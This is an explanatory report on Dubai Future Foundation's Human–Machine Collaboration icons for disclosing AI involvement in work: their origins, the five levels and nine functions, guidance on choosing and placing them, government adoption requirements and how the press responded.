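# Dubai's Human–Machine Collaboration icons for labelling AI involvement in work

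## Where the icons came from and why they take this form

The Human–Machine Collaboration icons (HMC icons) are black-and-white symbols that authors use to declare how much people and machines shaped a report, article, video or other work. An author chooses one of five level icons, from All human to All machine, and places it beside function icons for the stages of work it covers, such as writing or translation. The Dubai Future Foundation (DFF), a Dubai government foresight body established in 2016, developed the icons and released them in July 2025.

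Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, Crown Prince of Dubai and Deputy Prime Minister of the United Arab Emirates, approved the launch of the icons on 16 July 2025 and directed Dubai Government entities to start using them, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed approves launch of pioneering human-machine collaboration classification system*. Sheikh Hamdan, who also praised the icons, chairs the board of trustees of DFF, which made them.

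### A declaration in place of a test

The idea predates the icons by about sixteen months. In March 2024 DFF released that year's edition of *The Global 50*, a report on opportunities for the future. Opportunity 41, Dubai Future Foundation's *The Post-Turing Era* (2024), opens with a question: "What if we had a Turing declaration for human intelligence?" The name alludes to Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if it can hold a conversation without anyone detecting that it is a machine. DFF considered the test obsolete, citing claims that ChatGPT and Google's LaMDA had already passed it. It also thought technology was moving too fast for a broader test, covering authorship or content ownership, to be practical. It proposed a formal statement of how original the thought in a work is and how much human and machine intelligence went into it.

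That makes authors responsible for declaring machine involvement instead of relying on a judge to detect it, and the HMC icons still work this way. Opportunity 41 itself has no icons, levels or list of stages. DFF hoped that a declaration would make human intelligence more valuable and turn education and research towards critical thinking. It also warned that people might come to prefer machine-generated content, leaving original thinkers with little impact or return. A label doesn't prevent that, since readers who prefer machine work can use the label to find it.

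The icons' structure was in place a year later. A draft of Dubai Future Foundation's *Framework for Research and Publications Standards for Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), dated "XX April 2025", already has the five levels, the nine functions and the reasons for rejecting other designs. The finished white paper followed under the same title on 15 July, the day before the launch. The foundation made only minor changes to the draft. It rearranged some passages, wrote that the icons would not always give a clear "delineation" of the collaboration instead of a clear "distribution", and added a sentence to its case against percentages.

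The Dubai Future Foundation (DFF) also published a beta web page, *Icons for human-machine collaboration (HMC)*, in mid-2025. The page's text defines eight functions, beginning with "Conceptualisation", but the nine icons below it replace "Conceptualisation" with "Ideation" and add "Literature Review". The April draft already used both newer names, so the web text probably comes from an even earlier version. The 2026 version of the page is still a beta and has the same mismatch.

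### What the icons are for, and what they cover

DFF's main stated aim is transparency, so that readers, researchers and decision-makers can see at a glance how far machines shaped a piece of research. It gives particular weight to readers who will base a decision on that research. The 2026 version of Dubai Future Foundation's web page *Icons for human-machine collaboration (HMC)* adds that the icons should encourage "honest self-assessment". The third aim is accountability. Heba Chehade, DFF's head of foresight research, told Khaleej Times in *Schools to courts* (2025) that the team began by asking how a framework could empower researchers to "self-declare" and so increase accountability.

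In the same interview, Chehade contrasted the icons with detection tools and watermarks, which apply only to the finished output and have technical limits. The HMC icons are process-based labels that record how people made something, not whether it is accurate. Outsiders can rarely reconstruct that process, which is a fair argument for asking the author.

Honest disclosure may be harder to get than the aim implies. IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work* describes software developers at IBM who were supposed to tag code they had written with an AI assistant but were reluctant, some because they would have been embarrassed in front of their peers. A simple icon makes disclosure easier but does little to reduce that embarrassment.

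DFF defines "research and publications" broadly, as all intellectual and creative work in research, content creation and publication design. Its examples include academic papers, books, art, educational materials and technical documentation. The 2026 page also invites use on non-research content such as social media posts and videos, though the white paper had already offered the icons for content in "any industry, field or context".

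DFF chose the word "machine" over "artificial intelligence" to cover automation and robots and to leave room for future technologies. The 2026 page defines a machine as any digital technology that contributes to the work, including algorithms, automation tools, generative AI and robots. With this definition, DFF doesn't have to redefine AI every year or two. Read literally, though, it also covers spelling checkers, search engines and spreadsheet formulas, so hardly any report typed on a computer could carry the All human icon, which means that no machine was involved.

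DFF does not seem to intend such a strict reading. Chehade spoke of disclosing "where and how AI was involved", and most readers will probably take the icons that way. DFF could have used a narrower definition. *AI Influence Level (AIL)* (Miessler, 2023), a numbered scale for creative work, sets its lowest level at no AI involvement, so an essay typed without AI-based tools still counts as fully human. DFF's definition is broader, but it lacks a clear zero point.

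### The designs that DFF rejected

The white paper sets out three alternatives, each with a short reason.

One option was to use the level icons alone. DFF objected that when a work mixes approaches, a single level could dilute the human contribution or mislead readers about the machine's part. This is right. For example, if people write a report in English and a machine translates it into Arabic, "Human led" would hide the machine translation, and "Machine assisted" would understate the human writing.

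Miessler's scale, which gives a piece one number, has the same problem. Its rules exclude illustrations, so a post with an AI-generated header image can still score 0. Yet in the notes to the page explaining the scale, Miessler rates the parts separately, giving the original essay a 0, its header art and the later additions a 3, and the post as a whole a 2. Survey evidence also supports DFF's approach. When IBM Research asked 155 IBM workers how they would credit AI in different scenarios, both the amount and the kind of contribution mattered to them.

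DFF also decided against percentages because it considered any figure subjective and hard to standardise across functions. Interviews by He and Do, reported in *Exploring Industry Practices and Perspectives on AI Attribution in Co-Creative Use Cases*, support this concern. They spoke to 12 people who build or manage generative AI products at a large multinational company. One imagined a text in which a human did all the thinking and AI phrased every sentence, and found it "hard to give that a number". Another described asking for a chart and then for a series of changes, and wondered whether the result was 100% AI-generated or whether the guidance counted as a human contribution. A third saw no good way even to keep track of contributions, since users can edit anything at any point.

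DFF's argument against percentages also applies to the level icons. Whether a chapter was Human led or Machine assisted is a matter of opinion too, and the Dubai Media Office conceded at the launch that such evaluation often relies on personal judgement. Rough proportions are also workable. Creators put the Not By AI badge on work they made largely without AI, and Willison (2023) quotes its condition that a text contain less than 10% AI output. Fast Company Middle East describes a concept by the design firm Artefact that went further, a badge for mixed content with a ring that shows the ratio of human to machine work. A better reason to avoid percentages is that "Machine: 35%" looks like a measurement when nobody has measured anything, whereas five coarse levels are easier to recognise as judgements.

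The last alternative was to show functions without levels, marking each stage only as human or machine led. DFF says this would not meet its purpose of showing the extent of machine involvement. That nearly restates the goal, and it holds for icons, because a pictogram of a pen cannot show degree, but not for words. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure (AID) Framework*, by Weaver, a librarian at the University of Waterloo in Canada, sets out a written statement with headings for stages of the work and no levels. Under each heading, the person disclosing AI use describes what the tool did, for instance that ChatGPT produced the first draft of the survey instrument. A reader learns more about the extent of machine involvement from that description than from the label "Machine assisted".

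DFF's list of options leaves out a written statement. *More Human or More AI?* (2026), a study of disclosure in journalism, has since included a plain text version among its four prototypes, alongside a chatbot and two icon timelines, one arranged by role and the other by task. DFF leaves the type, brand and version of the AI to a paper's methods section. That works for research papers, but posters and videos have no methods section.

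Others have separately paired levels with functions, as DFF does. In *AI Declaration Statement Pressbook Template*, Amanda describes a disclosure page for open textbooks that combines Weaver's stages, adapted for teaching materials, with level labels from Fontys University of Applied Sciences in the Netherlands. Neither the stages nor the labels had been enough on their own for this purpose.

### The dial

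Both parts of the system have clear precedents, which DFF cites. SAE International, an engineering standards body, has a scale of driving automation that grades how much of the driving a car does. Creative Commons has small symbols that authors combine to show what others may do with their work. The HMC icons use a graded scale, as SAE does, and let authors combine its steps with other symbols, as Creative Commons does. Unlike the Creative Commons symbols, which stand for the terms of a copyright licence, the HMC icons don't grant or forbid anything.

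According to the Dubai Future Foundation's 2026 page, the design of the level icons began with the human as the central focus. The designers tried various shapes and settled on a circle, which they found the most intuitive way to show people and machines working together in repeated rounds. An arrow-like shape points towards the human or the machine to show who leads. Together the circle and the arrow suggest a dial that the user can turn. The team also tried shading, colours, other arrow positions, and icons in place of text, before finding that plain black and white worked best across contexts and backgrounds.

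Black and white also avoids the approval or disapproval that colour can imply, though DFF does not mention this advantage. Miessler chose muted tones for the badges of the AIL scale because bright green at the human end would look like praise and bright red at the other end like an accusation.

The five icons look alike on purpose, so that readers see them as points on one spectrum. Readers distinguish them by the direction of the arrow, which may be hard to see in a small symbol in a footnote. DFF describes no trial in which readers had to interpret the icons, either in the white paper or in its account of the design.

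### Were they the "world's first"?

Sheikh Hamdan called the set "the world's first Human–Machine Collaboration Icons", and the Dubai Media Office called the system a global first. The set was first only in the narrow sense that no earlier one had that exact name, but icons or classifications that disclose AI's part in a work had appeared more than two years earlier.

The Not By AI badges were in circulation by March 2023. Hackaday's *A Badge For AI-Free Content* shows three versions, for work written, painted or produced "by human", but these mark only the near-absence of AI. *AI Usage Cards*, from the same month, proposes structured reports on the use of AI in research. Miessler posted the AIL scale in May 2023, and its badges came later. Peters's *Transparent Use of Artificial Intelligence*, also from 2023, provides Creative Commons-licensed acronyms and icons for declaring AI use. Dass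 (2024) offered free labels sorted by what the AI had done, including "AI Edited" and "AI Translated", which resemble function icons.

The nearest forerunner is a law article, *Attributing AI Authorship* (Avery, Abril and del Riego, 2024), which proposed a system of badges that mark the nature of AI involvement "from research to writing to editing". Its model, too, was Creative Commons. The authors' experiments suggested that using the badges may improve public perception and reduce legal risk. Weaver's written framework followed in November 2024.

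In May 2025, two months before Dubai's launch, IBM released its AI Attribution Toolkit, which turns answers to a questionnaire into a statement. The questionnaire covers how much the human did relative to the AI, what the AI contributed and who reviewed the result. The statement also has a short form. PyPI's *AI Attribution*, the page of a small program based on the toolkit, gives an example of a code for a mainly AI-generated work in which the AI made content edits when prompted and a person approved the outcome. The code ends with the model's name. IBM therefore released a system combining the degree and kind of contribution before DFF did, but DFF did not copy the idea from the toolkit, since its own April draft already had both parts.

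The vocabulary also had precedents. The white paper cites earlier research that sorted collaboration into equal, human-led and AI-led contributions, which are in effect the middle three of DFF's five levels.

The HMC icons are probably the first set of this kind that a government issued and told its own offices to use. They came before the icons in the European Union's code of practice on AI-generated content, which CWI, a Dutch research institute whose staff helped draft the code, reported in 2026. DFF may also have been the first to use separate pictograms for the degree of machine involvement and the stage of work, which authors can combine, but this is less certain because so many small schemes are in circulation.

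## How to choose and place the icons

Dubai Future Foundation's *Human–Machine Collaboration (HMC) Icons*, a mid-2025 FAQ page, has authors choose the level icon first and the function icons second. The opposite order is probably easier, since it is hard to judge how much machines contributed to a report before listing what went into it. After making that list, the author decides who led each stage, chooses the level, attaches the function icons and puts the label where readers will see it.

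### Listing the stages

The Dubai Future Foundation's white paper defines nine functions:

| Function icon | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Ideation | Generating and combining ideas, including brainstorming, framing the problem and designing the research method |
| Literature Review | Searching academic and other research to understand a subject or frame research questions |
| Data collection | Gathering information through primary or secondary research |
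| Data analysis | Applying qualitative or quantitative methods to that information |
| Data interpretation | Drawing themes and conclusions from the data through critical analysis and reflection |
| Writing | Expressing opinions, presenting findings and giving critical analysis in written language |
| Translation | Converting the authoritative text into another language while keeping its meaning and intent |
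| Visuals | Images, charts, motion graphics and other elements that convey information visually |
| Design | Organising visual and functional elements into a report, presentation, podcast or video |

Authors include only the functions that were part of their process. DFF chose the most common stages, so some work has no icon of its own. Editing fits most naturally under Writing, and transcribing interviews under Data collection. Some functions also overlap, so sorting interview answers by theme could be analysis or interpretation.

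Authors should use these definitions instead of the older list of eight on the Dubai Future Foundation (DFF) web page *Icons for human-machine collaboration (HMC)*. In the August 2026 version of that page, the word "Instrument" follows the names of the nine icons. It does not appear in an April 2026 copy, and DFF neither defines it nor mentions it in the page's FAQ. It may be a tenth icon, perhaps for questionnaires and other research instruments, or just a stray caption. Until DFF explains the word, authors should use only the nine icons and put questionnaire design under Ideation, which already includes research methods.

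### Choosing the level

The table below combines the roles in the white paper with the definitions that the Dubai Media Office published at the launch.

| Level icon | Human role | Machine role | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| All human | All human | None | People produce the content with no machine involvement |
| Human led | Leader | Oversight | People produce the content; a machine checks, corrects or improves it |
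| Machine assisted | Collaborator | Collaborator | People and machines produce the content together, in repeated rounds |
| Machine led | Oversight | Leader | A machine takes the lead in producing the content; people check, correct or improve it |
| All machine | None | All machine | A machine generates the content with no human input |

"Oversight" here means checking and improving work, not having authority over it. A grammar tool has oversight of an essay even if the writer ignores half its suggestions.

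Between April and August 2026, the Dubai Future Foundation added criteria for the middle three levels to its web page. "Led" refers to who initiated and led that part of the work. "Machine assisted" means that people and machines work in repeated rounds until the output meets the acceptance criteria set at the start of the project. The foundation says this level is less clear-cut.

The meaning of "led", which DFF calls clear, can be hard to apply when one party initiates the work and the other produces it. If someone asks a chatbot for a briefing note and then checks the result, the launch definition makes the note Machine led. If initiating were enough, almost everything would be Human led, because a person nearly always asks for the work. A more useful test, though not one that DFF gives, is who produced the first full version. The work is Human led if a person wrote that version and a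 machine corrected it, and Machine led if the roles were reversed. If the first full version grew out of an exchange between them, Machine assisted fits best.

The criterion for Machine assisted is also hard to apply to informal work, because few people write down acceptance criteria before starting a blog post. For such work, authors will have to rely on the other half of the definition, the repeated exchange between people and machines. DFF asks only that the two work together iteratively, not that they contribute equally, although Clyde & Co's *AI in the Spotlight* (2025), a law firm's guide to the icons, describes this level as a "balanced workflow".

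DFF illustrates the difference with visuals. Human led visuals begin with a person's concept, direction and original imagery, with little or no machine input at that stage. Machine assisted visuals use AI or similar tools from the start to help generate or enhance the imagery. By this standard, a photograph that an editor later retouches with AI is Human led, and an illustration that a designer develops from AI sketches is Machine assisted. Human led doesn't fit if a designer has a precise concept but gets the first image from a generator, because the work didn't begin with original imagery.

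DFF also relates the levels to three terms from AI design: human-in-the-loop, where a person takes part in decisions; human-on-the-loop, where a person supervises them; and human-out-of-the-loop, where a person has no role. These correspond roughly to Machine assisted, Machine led and All machine, although DFF gives no exact mapping.

### One level or several

DFF's instructions leave it unclear whether a report gets one level icon or several. According to Gulf News' *Sheikh Hamdan launches human-machine icons*, users can choose one primary icon for the overall level, then add function icons for the stages where people and machines collaborated. *An analysis of Dubai's new Human-Machine Collaboration Classification System*, by the international law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, describes the same two steps.

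In the white paper, the Dubai Future Foundation (DFF) instead tells users to match the level icon with "the respective research and publication function(s)", as it did in its April 2025 draft. This suggests that each function is given a level and that functions at the same level share a level icon. The wording isn't decisive, because DFF also writes of "one" icon representing collaboration and "others" representing functions, which sounds like a single level.

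Other evidence favours matching. DFF's criterion for "led" concerns who led "the specific aspect" of the process, and its example contrasts two kinds of visuals, not two kinds of report. Matching also better addresses DFF's objection to using level icons alone, because a single level with a list of functions shows readers where machines contributed but not how much they did at each stage. DFF's web page links to two sample labels, one for non-research content, but its written guidance does not settle the question.

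Dubai Future Foundation (DFF) sometimes uses more than one label in a publication. DFF's *Future Opportunities Report* (2026), that year's edition of The Global 50, has one set of icons for the chapter "Our View of the Future" and another for the "Opportunities". The companion report on megatrends, DFF's *The Global 50* (2026), has a single heading for its icons. In DFF's *Future Opportunities Report* (2025), a special edition in which outside experts comment on 14 opportunities, a note refers readers to the icons in each contribution. Authors can therefore use separate labels for different chapters or contributors. This practice fits both readings, since each set could have one level or several.

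### A worked example

DFF's Heba Chehade told Khaleej Times that a policy report on urban development, for example, would benefit from the icons. Suppose a government department writes one. Staff interview residents. An AI tool tags each passage of the transcripts by topic, and an analyst checks the tags. An official drafts the text and a chatbot corrects it. Software translates the report into Arabic and a translator edits the result. Finally, an analyst and an AI tool make the charts together over several rounds.

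| Stage | Function icon | Level if matched to the function | Level if there is one for the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews by staff | Data collection | All human | No function icon |
| AI coding, checked by an analyst | Data analysis | Machine led | Machine assisted |
| Human draft, corrected by a chatbot | Writing | Human led | Machine assisted |
| Machine translation, edited by a person | Translation | Machine led | Machine assisted |
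| Charts made jointly | Visuals | Machine assisted | Machine assisted |

The last column assumes that the department chooses Machine assisted as the overall level, which is a reasonable compromise because it lies in the middle of the levels for the five stages. Another author could justify Human led, because people conducted the interviews and drafted the text. DFF has no rule for combining several stages into one level, so both labels would be acceptable.

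With Machine assisted as the overall level, the label is accurate only for the charts. It makes the writing look more automated than it was, and the analysis and translation look less automated. The error matters most for the analysis, because the report's findings depend on how the AI sorted the interviews, and a policymaker might want to inspect that work before relying on them. The label also leaves out the interviews, because on this reading function icons mark only the stages where people and machines collaborated. Readers therefore can't tell whether people collected the data without machines or nobody collected any.

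A label that gives one level for all functions can distinguish far fewer cases than one that gives each function its own level. The nine functions can form 2⁹ − 1 = 511 non-empty lists, so combining a list with one of the five levels allows at most 5 × 511 = 2,555 labels. If each function can be absent or have any of the five levels, there are 6⁹ − 1 = 10,077,695 labels. Most of these will never occur, but the extra detail takes up little space. The longest label that matches levels to functions needs five level icons and nine function icons, four more icons than the longest label with one level.

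Matching is therefore the better default, and DFF's guidance does not forbid it. If a template has room for only one level, the author can add a sentence about the exceptions.

Dubai Future Foundation already supplements its icons with text. According to the disclaimer in its report *Social Robots and Society* (2026), generative AI helped with grammar, summarising, copy-editing and translation, under human editorial oversight. AI also created some of the images from prompts based on the report's content, and asterisks mark ideas that it inspired. The disclaimer refers readers to the HMC icons for specific disclosures.

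Some of this is easy to convert into icons. Grammar and copy-editing suggest Human led for Writing. Summarising has no icon, and could belong under Literature Review or Writing. The translation might be Machine led if people edited a machine's version, or Machine assisted if they worked with the machine throughout. No single level fits Visuals, because some images came from AI and others from Unsplash, a photo library. Captions on individual images, which DFF also uses in this report, solve that problem better than another icon would.

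### Hard cases

DFF defines "machine" so broadly that, taken literally, using even a spellchecker or a search engine would rule out the All human icon. Clyde & Co interprets All human as work with "no AI involvement", which would allow a basic spellchecker but not a writing assistant built on generative AI.

One workable compromise, which DFF has not endorsed, is to ignore tools that leave the choice of words and sources to the person. All human could then still cover work that used a spellchecker to flag typing errors or an ordinary list of search results, but not work that used a tool to rewrite sentences or summarise the studies. In doubtful cases, Human led is the safer choice, because a single overlooked tool can make All human false.

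At the other end of the scale, All machine means "no human input". Read strictly, hardly anything would qualify, since prompting the machine and setting up the software are both human input. The definitions make more sense if the boundary between All machine and Machine led depends on human review rather than on whether there was a prompt, though DFF does not address the point. If someone types one line into a chatbot and publishes the answer unread, All machine is less misleading than Machine led, which would falsely imply that somebody had verified the text. The question could become more common, as DFF expects that research may increasingly rely on autonomous processes after an uneven transition lasting anywhere from a couple of years to more than ten.

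But if a detailed prompt supplies the argument, evidence and structure, the person has contributed to the content. Ideation could then be labelled Human led or even All human, and Writing Machine led if the person checks the result. Giving Ideation and Writing separate levels also describes text that expresses human ideas in AI phrasing, which one of He and Do's interviewees found hard to assign a number to.

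Work that passes back and forth between a person and a machine is usually Machine assisted, but a text that starts as a person's work can also become Machine assisted through revision. Suppose someone writes a draft, a chatbot rewrites every paragraph, and the writer restores some passages before asking for another version. Although a person wrote the first full version, Machine assisted is more accurate than Human led once the chatbot goes beyond correcting errors and changes the substance or most of the wording. The choice is a personal judgement, and a short log of who produced and changed each version would give it some basis.

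DFF does not plan to issue specific guidelines for fields such as academic research or journalism, and leaves each sector or institution to set its own. It advises schools to create a policy on which icons apply, where and when. Any office that labels many documents needs a similar written policy covering spellcheckers, prompts and mixed work. Otherwise two colleagues may label the same report differently.

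### Placing the label and the terms of use

The Dubai Future Foundation (DFF) recommends placing the icons on the cover, in the footnotes or in the disclaimer section. Gulf News also mentions a bibliographic note. DFF's recent reports have them near the front. They are on page 2 with the recommended citation in the 2026 edition of The Global 50 and its megatrends companion, and on the page with the disclaimer and copyright notice in *Key Insights from the World's Largest Gathering of Futurists* (2026).

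The cover is the best place for readers who want to know at a glance, since many people skip the disclaimer. Footnotes suit mixed work, because an author can put a label next to the chapter or chart it describes. DFF gives no separate advice on icon placement for videos and social media posts. Putting the icons inside the image or video is probably best, as people often share these without the caption.

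Wherever the icons go, the author should also write out the levels and functions. In the 2026 edition of The Global 50, the only text with the icons is headings and a link to DFF's web page, so people who use screen-reading software could miss the levels unless the images have text descriptions. A written note can also include details that an icon can't show, such as which tools the team avoided. For example, DFF's chief executive, Khalfan Belhoul, writes in the foreword to the *Key Insights* report on the 2025 Dubai Future Forum that the team did not use AI note-takers to summarise the sessions.

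DFF owns the copyright in the icons, but anyone can use them free of charge and without permission. The FAQ does not cover redrawing or recolouring them. The *Key Insights* report's Creative Commons licence allows adaptation but excludes logos and trademarked material, and it does not specifically mention the icons. Using them unaltered is safer and keeps them recognisable.

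## Who has to use the icons, who does, and how they were received

Anyone may use the HMC icons. They are optional for most authors but mandatory for Dubai's government departments, and perhaps for the firms that work with them. It is unclear how far the requirement extends, because DFF and the government described it differently within about a week of each other.

### What the official statements require

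| Statement | Dubai Government entities | Organisations working with them | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| White paper by Dubai Future Foundation, 15 July 2025 | Invited | Invited | Invited |
| Directive announced by Dubai Media Office, 16 July 2025 | Told to "start adopting" the icons in research and knowledge work | Not mentioned | Invited |
| Online FAQ by Dubai Future Foundation | Not voluntary | Not voluntary | Voluntary |
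| DFF's Heba Chehade in Khaleej Times, 22 July 2025 | Directed to use the icons, without policing or penalties | Partners interested; no duty mentioned | Voluntary |

The last row looks contradictory. Khaleej Times described the icons as currently voluntary and open to anyone, in Dubai or elsewhere, and made no exception for government. In the same interview, Chehade said that Sheikh Hamdan had directed all Dubai Government entities to integrate them into their research. "Voluntary" most likely referred to the general public. Asked about monitoring, Chehade said the system was not meant as a regulatory or policing tool.

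Of the four statements, the directive has the most authority. Sheikh Hamdan chairs the Executive Council, which oversees Dubai's government departments, so a department has good reason to treat the directive as an order even without a statute. But the announcement sets no deadline, reporting duty or penalty, and a department could claim to have "started adopting" the icons after labelling a single report.

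The duty on contractors has a weaker basis. It appears in the FAQ of the Dubai Future Foundation (DFF) but not in the announcement of the directive. In an earlier version of its web page, DFF wrote that content creators "may voluntarily opt-in" and made no exceptions. Gulf News nevertheless reported at the launch, citing DFF, that the icons were "now mandatory" for government entities and those working with them. As of August 2026, DFF's page still included the exception to voluntary use but cited no law, decree or procurement rule for it. A contract clause would bind a private company much more firmly than an FAQ entry.

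In August 2025 the law firm Clyde & Co described the icons as mandatory for government entities and those working with them, but found it "somewhat unclear" whether that meant every company providing services to the government. It thought the requirement was likely to apply to those who produce research or content for the government or on its behalf. Another law firm, Norton Rose Fulbright, also treated the icons as mandatory for both groups. It expected decree-laws and regulatory guidance to follow, and left open whether Dubai would penalise people who fail to disclose their use of AI or disclose it dishonestly. Penalties would be a change of approach, since Chehade presented the system as an alternative to enforcing compliance.

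Clyde & Co also called the system a mandatory "traffic light system" for the use of AI. The comparison is misleading because the HMC icons don't permit or forbid anything. A department could publish a report labelled All machine and comply fully with the directive.

The firm's table of legal implications lists "No disclosure required" for All human work and "Full disclosure required" for the other four levels. DFF makes no such distinction. If the first entry means that authors can leave the icon off, readers could not tell a report that people wrote unaided from one whose authors ignored the directive. Chehade's guiding principle, that any output which informs decisions and affects society should include the icons, has no exemption for human work either. Departments should therefore label All human reports too. "Full disclosure" also goes further than DFF, which asks only for a level and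 the relevant functions.

### What this means for departments, contractors and private authors

A government department should treat the icons as required on the research reports, studies and strategies it publishes. Chehade's principle also covers public communications, although the directive covers only "research and knowledge-based endeavours". A transport strategy needs a label under Chehade's test, but a notice about holiday opening hours does not. Many documents will fall between these two, and the department has to decide which of them to label. There is no deadline, so it makes sense to begin with new publications that other people will rely on. DFF similarly advises schools to start with the most critical work, such as final-year assignments that outside examiners mark.

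For contractors, the FAQ is too broad to follow literally, because "those working with the Dubai Government" covers whole organisations rather than specific pieces of work. A consultancy with one government client would have to label its own newsletter, and the rule would cover even a catering company that writes no publications. Clyde & Co's narrower reading is much more sensible. A firm that writes a study, makes a video or translates a report for a department should expect to label it, and a university that publishes jointly with a department is in a similar position.

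There is a practical reason to do so even if the legal duty is doubtful. A department can't label outsourced work accurately unless the contractor explains how it was made. If an agency delivers an Arabic translation, only the agency knows whether a translator wrote it or edited a machine translation. The two sides should settle this before the work begins. The contractor should also check the tender documents and the contract, since a clause there would apply regardless of the FAQ.

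A private author with no government work does not have to use the icons unless an employer, client or school requires them. Using them does not satisfy labelling laws elsewhere. As Norton Rose Fulbright points out, China, California and the European Union have their own disclosure rules, and organisations subject to them will need other tools, though they could also use the icons. Some of those rules concern labels that software can read, unlike a symbol printed on a cover.

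Authors remain responsible for the work they label, however much of it a machine produced. Dubai Future Foundation rejects the idea that they could disown poor content by tagging it as AI work, saying "Disclosure is not a disclaimer." A contractor who delivers a faulty translation, for example, can't use the Machine led icon as an excuse.

### The Dubai AI Seal

Dubai has used government contracts to promote another AI scheme. In April 2025 the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence, a division of DFF, announced the Dubai AI Seal, a certificate for companies that sell AI consulting, development, infrastructure and related services. It has six tiers, from E up to S, with S for companies that have the greatest impact on Dubai's AI economy. In October 2025 the Department of Finance urged government entities to give AI service and consultancy contracts only to certified companies, according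 to The National's *Dubai Finance Department urges government agencies to use companies with AI seals*. The same article also says government entities require the seal from sellers of AI services, so, as with the icons, it is unclear whether the seal is mandatory or only encouraged.

To get a seal, a company must have "proven and verified activities in Dubai", whereas an HMC label is a self-declaration about one piece of work. A company's seal therefore doesn't show how much of a particular report its staff wrote. A firm might need the seal to win an AI consultancy contract and the icons for the report it delivers.

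The incentives also differ. A company without a seal risks losing government business, but neither the directive nor the FAQ sets any consequence for leaving out an icon. If Dubai wanted contractors to use the icons, a clause in its standard contracts would probably achieve more than the FAQ has.

That would not make the labels accurate. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, approved of the seal but told The National that certification could become "a box-ticking exercise". The danger is greater with the icons, because authors label their own work and nobody has to check the labels.

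### Does DFF label its own reports?

Dubai Future Foundation (DFF) set itself a stricter rule than the government's, promising on its web page that every research report would display the icons from 15 July 2025, the date of the white paper. A week later, Chehade said DFF had implemented them immediately.

The Dubai Future Foundation's publications list has ten entries dated between that day and 15 July 2026. Some clearly fulfil the promise, including the 2026 edition of The Global 50 and the *Key Insights* report on the Dubai Future Forum. The December 2025 special edition refers readers to icons in each contribution.

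Other reports are harder to classify. Dubai Future Foundation's *The Future of Energy*, on collecting solar power in space, came out on 19 November 2025, four months after the promise. According to its legal disclaimer, generative AI helped with grammar, copy-editing, translation and image production, under human editorial oversight. This useful disclosure would convert fairly easily into icons for Writing, Translation and Visuals. But neither the disclaimer nor the page with the recommended citation, where *The Global 50* has its label, mentions the icons.

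Timing may explain this, since much of the work came before the launch. The report's references show that its researchers were consulting sources in May and June 2025, and some of their interviews date from 2024. Unfamiliarity with the icons can't be the reason, because Chehade is one of seven DFF staff named in the acknowledgements. In any case, the promise depended on when DFF published a report, not on when it began the research.

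In the January 2026 report on social robots, a note from the Dubai Future Foundation refers readers to "the HMC icons in each contribution", but the report is a single continuous text with no separate contributions. The special edition, published less than a month earlier, has an identical note, which makes sense there because outside experts wrote the individual pieces. The foundation may have copied the note from one report to the other. The social robots report has no heading for an HMC label, although an icon could still appear as an uncaptioned image.

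Dubai Future Foundation's *The Sandbox Perspective* (2026), about a scheme for testing new products under regulators' supervision, has no text about the icons on its title page, in its table of contents or in its foreword. The report may still carry the label elsewhere, since the foundation also allows authors to put it in a disclaimer.

DFF uses the icons regularly, especially in its main foresight series, but it has not shown that it uses them in every research report. Readers therefore can't assume that a DFF report without a visible label is All human. The space solar report, for example, has no label on its citation page, but its authors used AI.

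### Use outside DFF

In July 2025 Chehade told Khaleej Times that DFF's research partners, including research institutions and government bodies, had shown "significant interest and commitment". Chehade named none of them, and was "eager to see" which organisations would lead the way.

In the rest of the interview, Chehade mainly described expected uses. Schools and universities might ask for the icons on assignments, and consultants might add them to market advice or client reports. Law firms could show where human expertise played a critical part in their court recommendations. Media, art and advertising professionals could show the balance between human creativity and machine help. The newspaper's headline, "Schools to courts", makes adoption sound more advanced than it was, as Chehade did not claim that any court or school had adopted the icons.

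The official announcements, press reports and legal commentaries discussed here name no government department, university, school, publisher or company outside DFF that uses the icons. Some may use them without publicity, particularly in internal documents. The closest documented case is the special edition of The Global 50, where the icons accompany contributions by outside experts. DFF published that edition, so it does not show that the contributors' own organisations have adopted the icons.

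DFF still marked its HMC web page "Beta Version" in August 2026, more than a year after Sheikh Hamdan told departments to begin using the icons. DFF continues to invite feedback and could still change the icons or their definitions, which gives a cautious department a reason to wait before changing its templates.

### How the press, lawyers and businesses responded

Most of the Gulf press repeated the announcement. Arab News' *Dubai launches world's first human–machine icon classification system* reproduced Sheikh Hamdan's statement and the directive to government entities. Combs's launch-day article for The National, *Sheikh Hamdan announces new icon designs aimed at AI transparency*, added some background on the UAE's AI ambitions and noted DFF's promise about its own reports. It did not mention the directive, so someone who read only that article would have thought the icons were optional.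 Gulf News opened with the obligation, and its readers would have thought that every government contractor had a new duty.

Euronews was more openly promotional. Aliakbarova (2025), in *Dubai launches world's first icon classification for Human–Machine Collaboration for AI transparency*, wrote that Dubai had "planted a bold flag" and compared the icons with the founding of the Emirates airline and the UAE's Mars probe. The only outside source, the head of a Dubai technology firm, spoke about AI in general. Aliakbarova also described the UAE's AI market as skyrocketing from €29.7 billion to €234 million, but those figures would mean a fall of more than 99%. More importantly, she wrote that the icons show "exactly" how people and machines work together, a level of precision that DFF itself does not claim.

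The law firms were more useful because they asked whom the system binds and what happens to those who ignore it. But they wrote for clients who might have to comply, and they said little about whether the five levels are good categories.

The most substantial comments on the design came from business. Fast Company Middle East's *What’s the future of AI-driven creativity in Dubai?* asked four executives what the icons might mean for creative work, and all four favoured disclosure. They work for Core42, Dataiku, Endava and Informatica, technology companies with a commercial interest in making AI an accepted part of creative work. Raghu Chakravarthi of Core42, for instance, hoped that labels would "normalize AI as a creative partner". The article quotes no designers, writers, artists or publishers, nor any researchers or librarians, who would also have to apply or interpret the labels.

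The executives had reservations. Sid Bhatia of Dataiku told Fast Company Middle East that any classification risks oversimplifying, and that some people may dismiss work as soon as they see it labelled "machine-generated". In 2024 DFF had worried about the reverse, that audiences would come to prefer machine-made content. Levent Ergin of Informatica shared Bhatia's concern and thought the answer was to educate the public. Ergin also thought the backlash against an AI-generated model in a Guess advertisement in Vogue was about AI replacing creativity and setting unrealistic standards, not the mere presence of AI. An HMC label would have disclosed how AI was used in the advertisement but would not have addressed either complaint.

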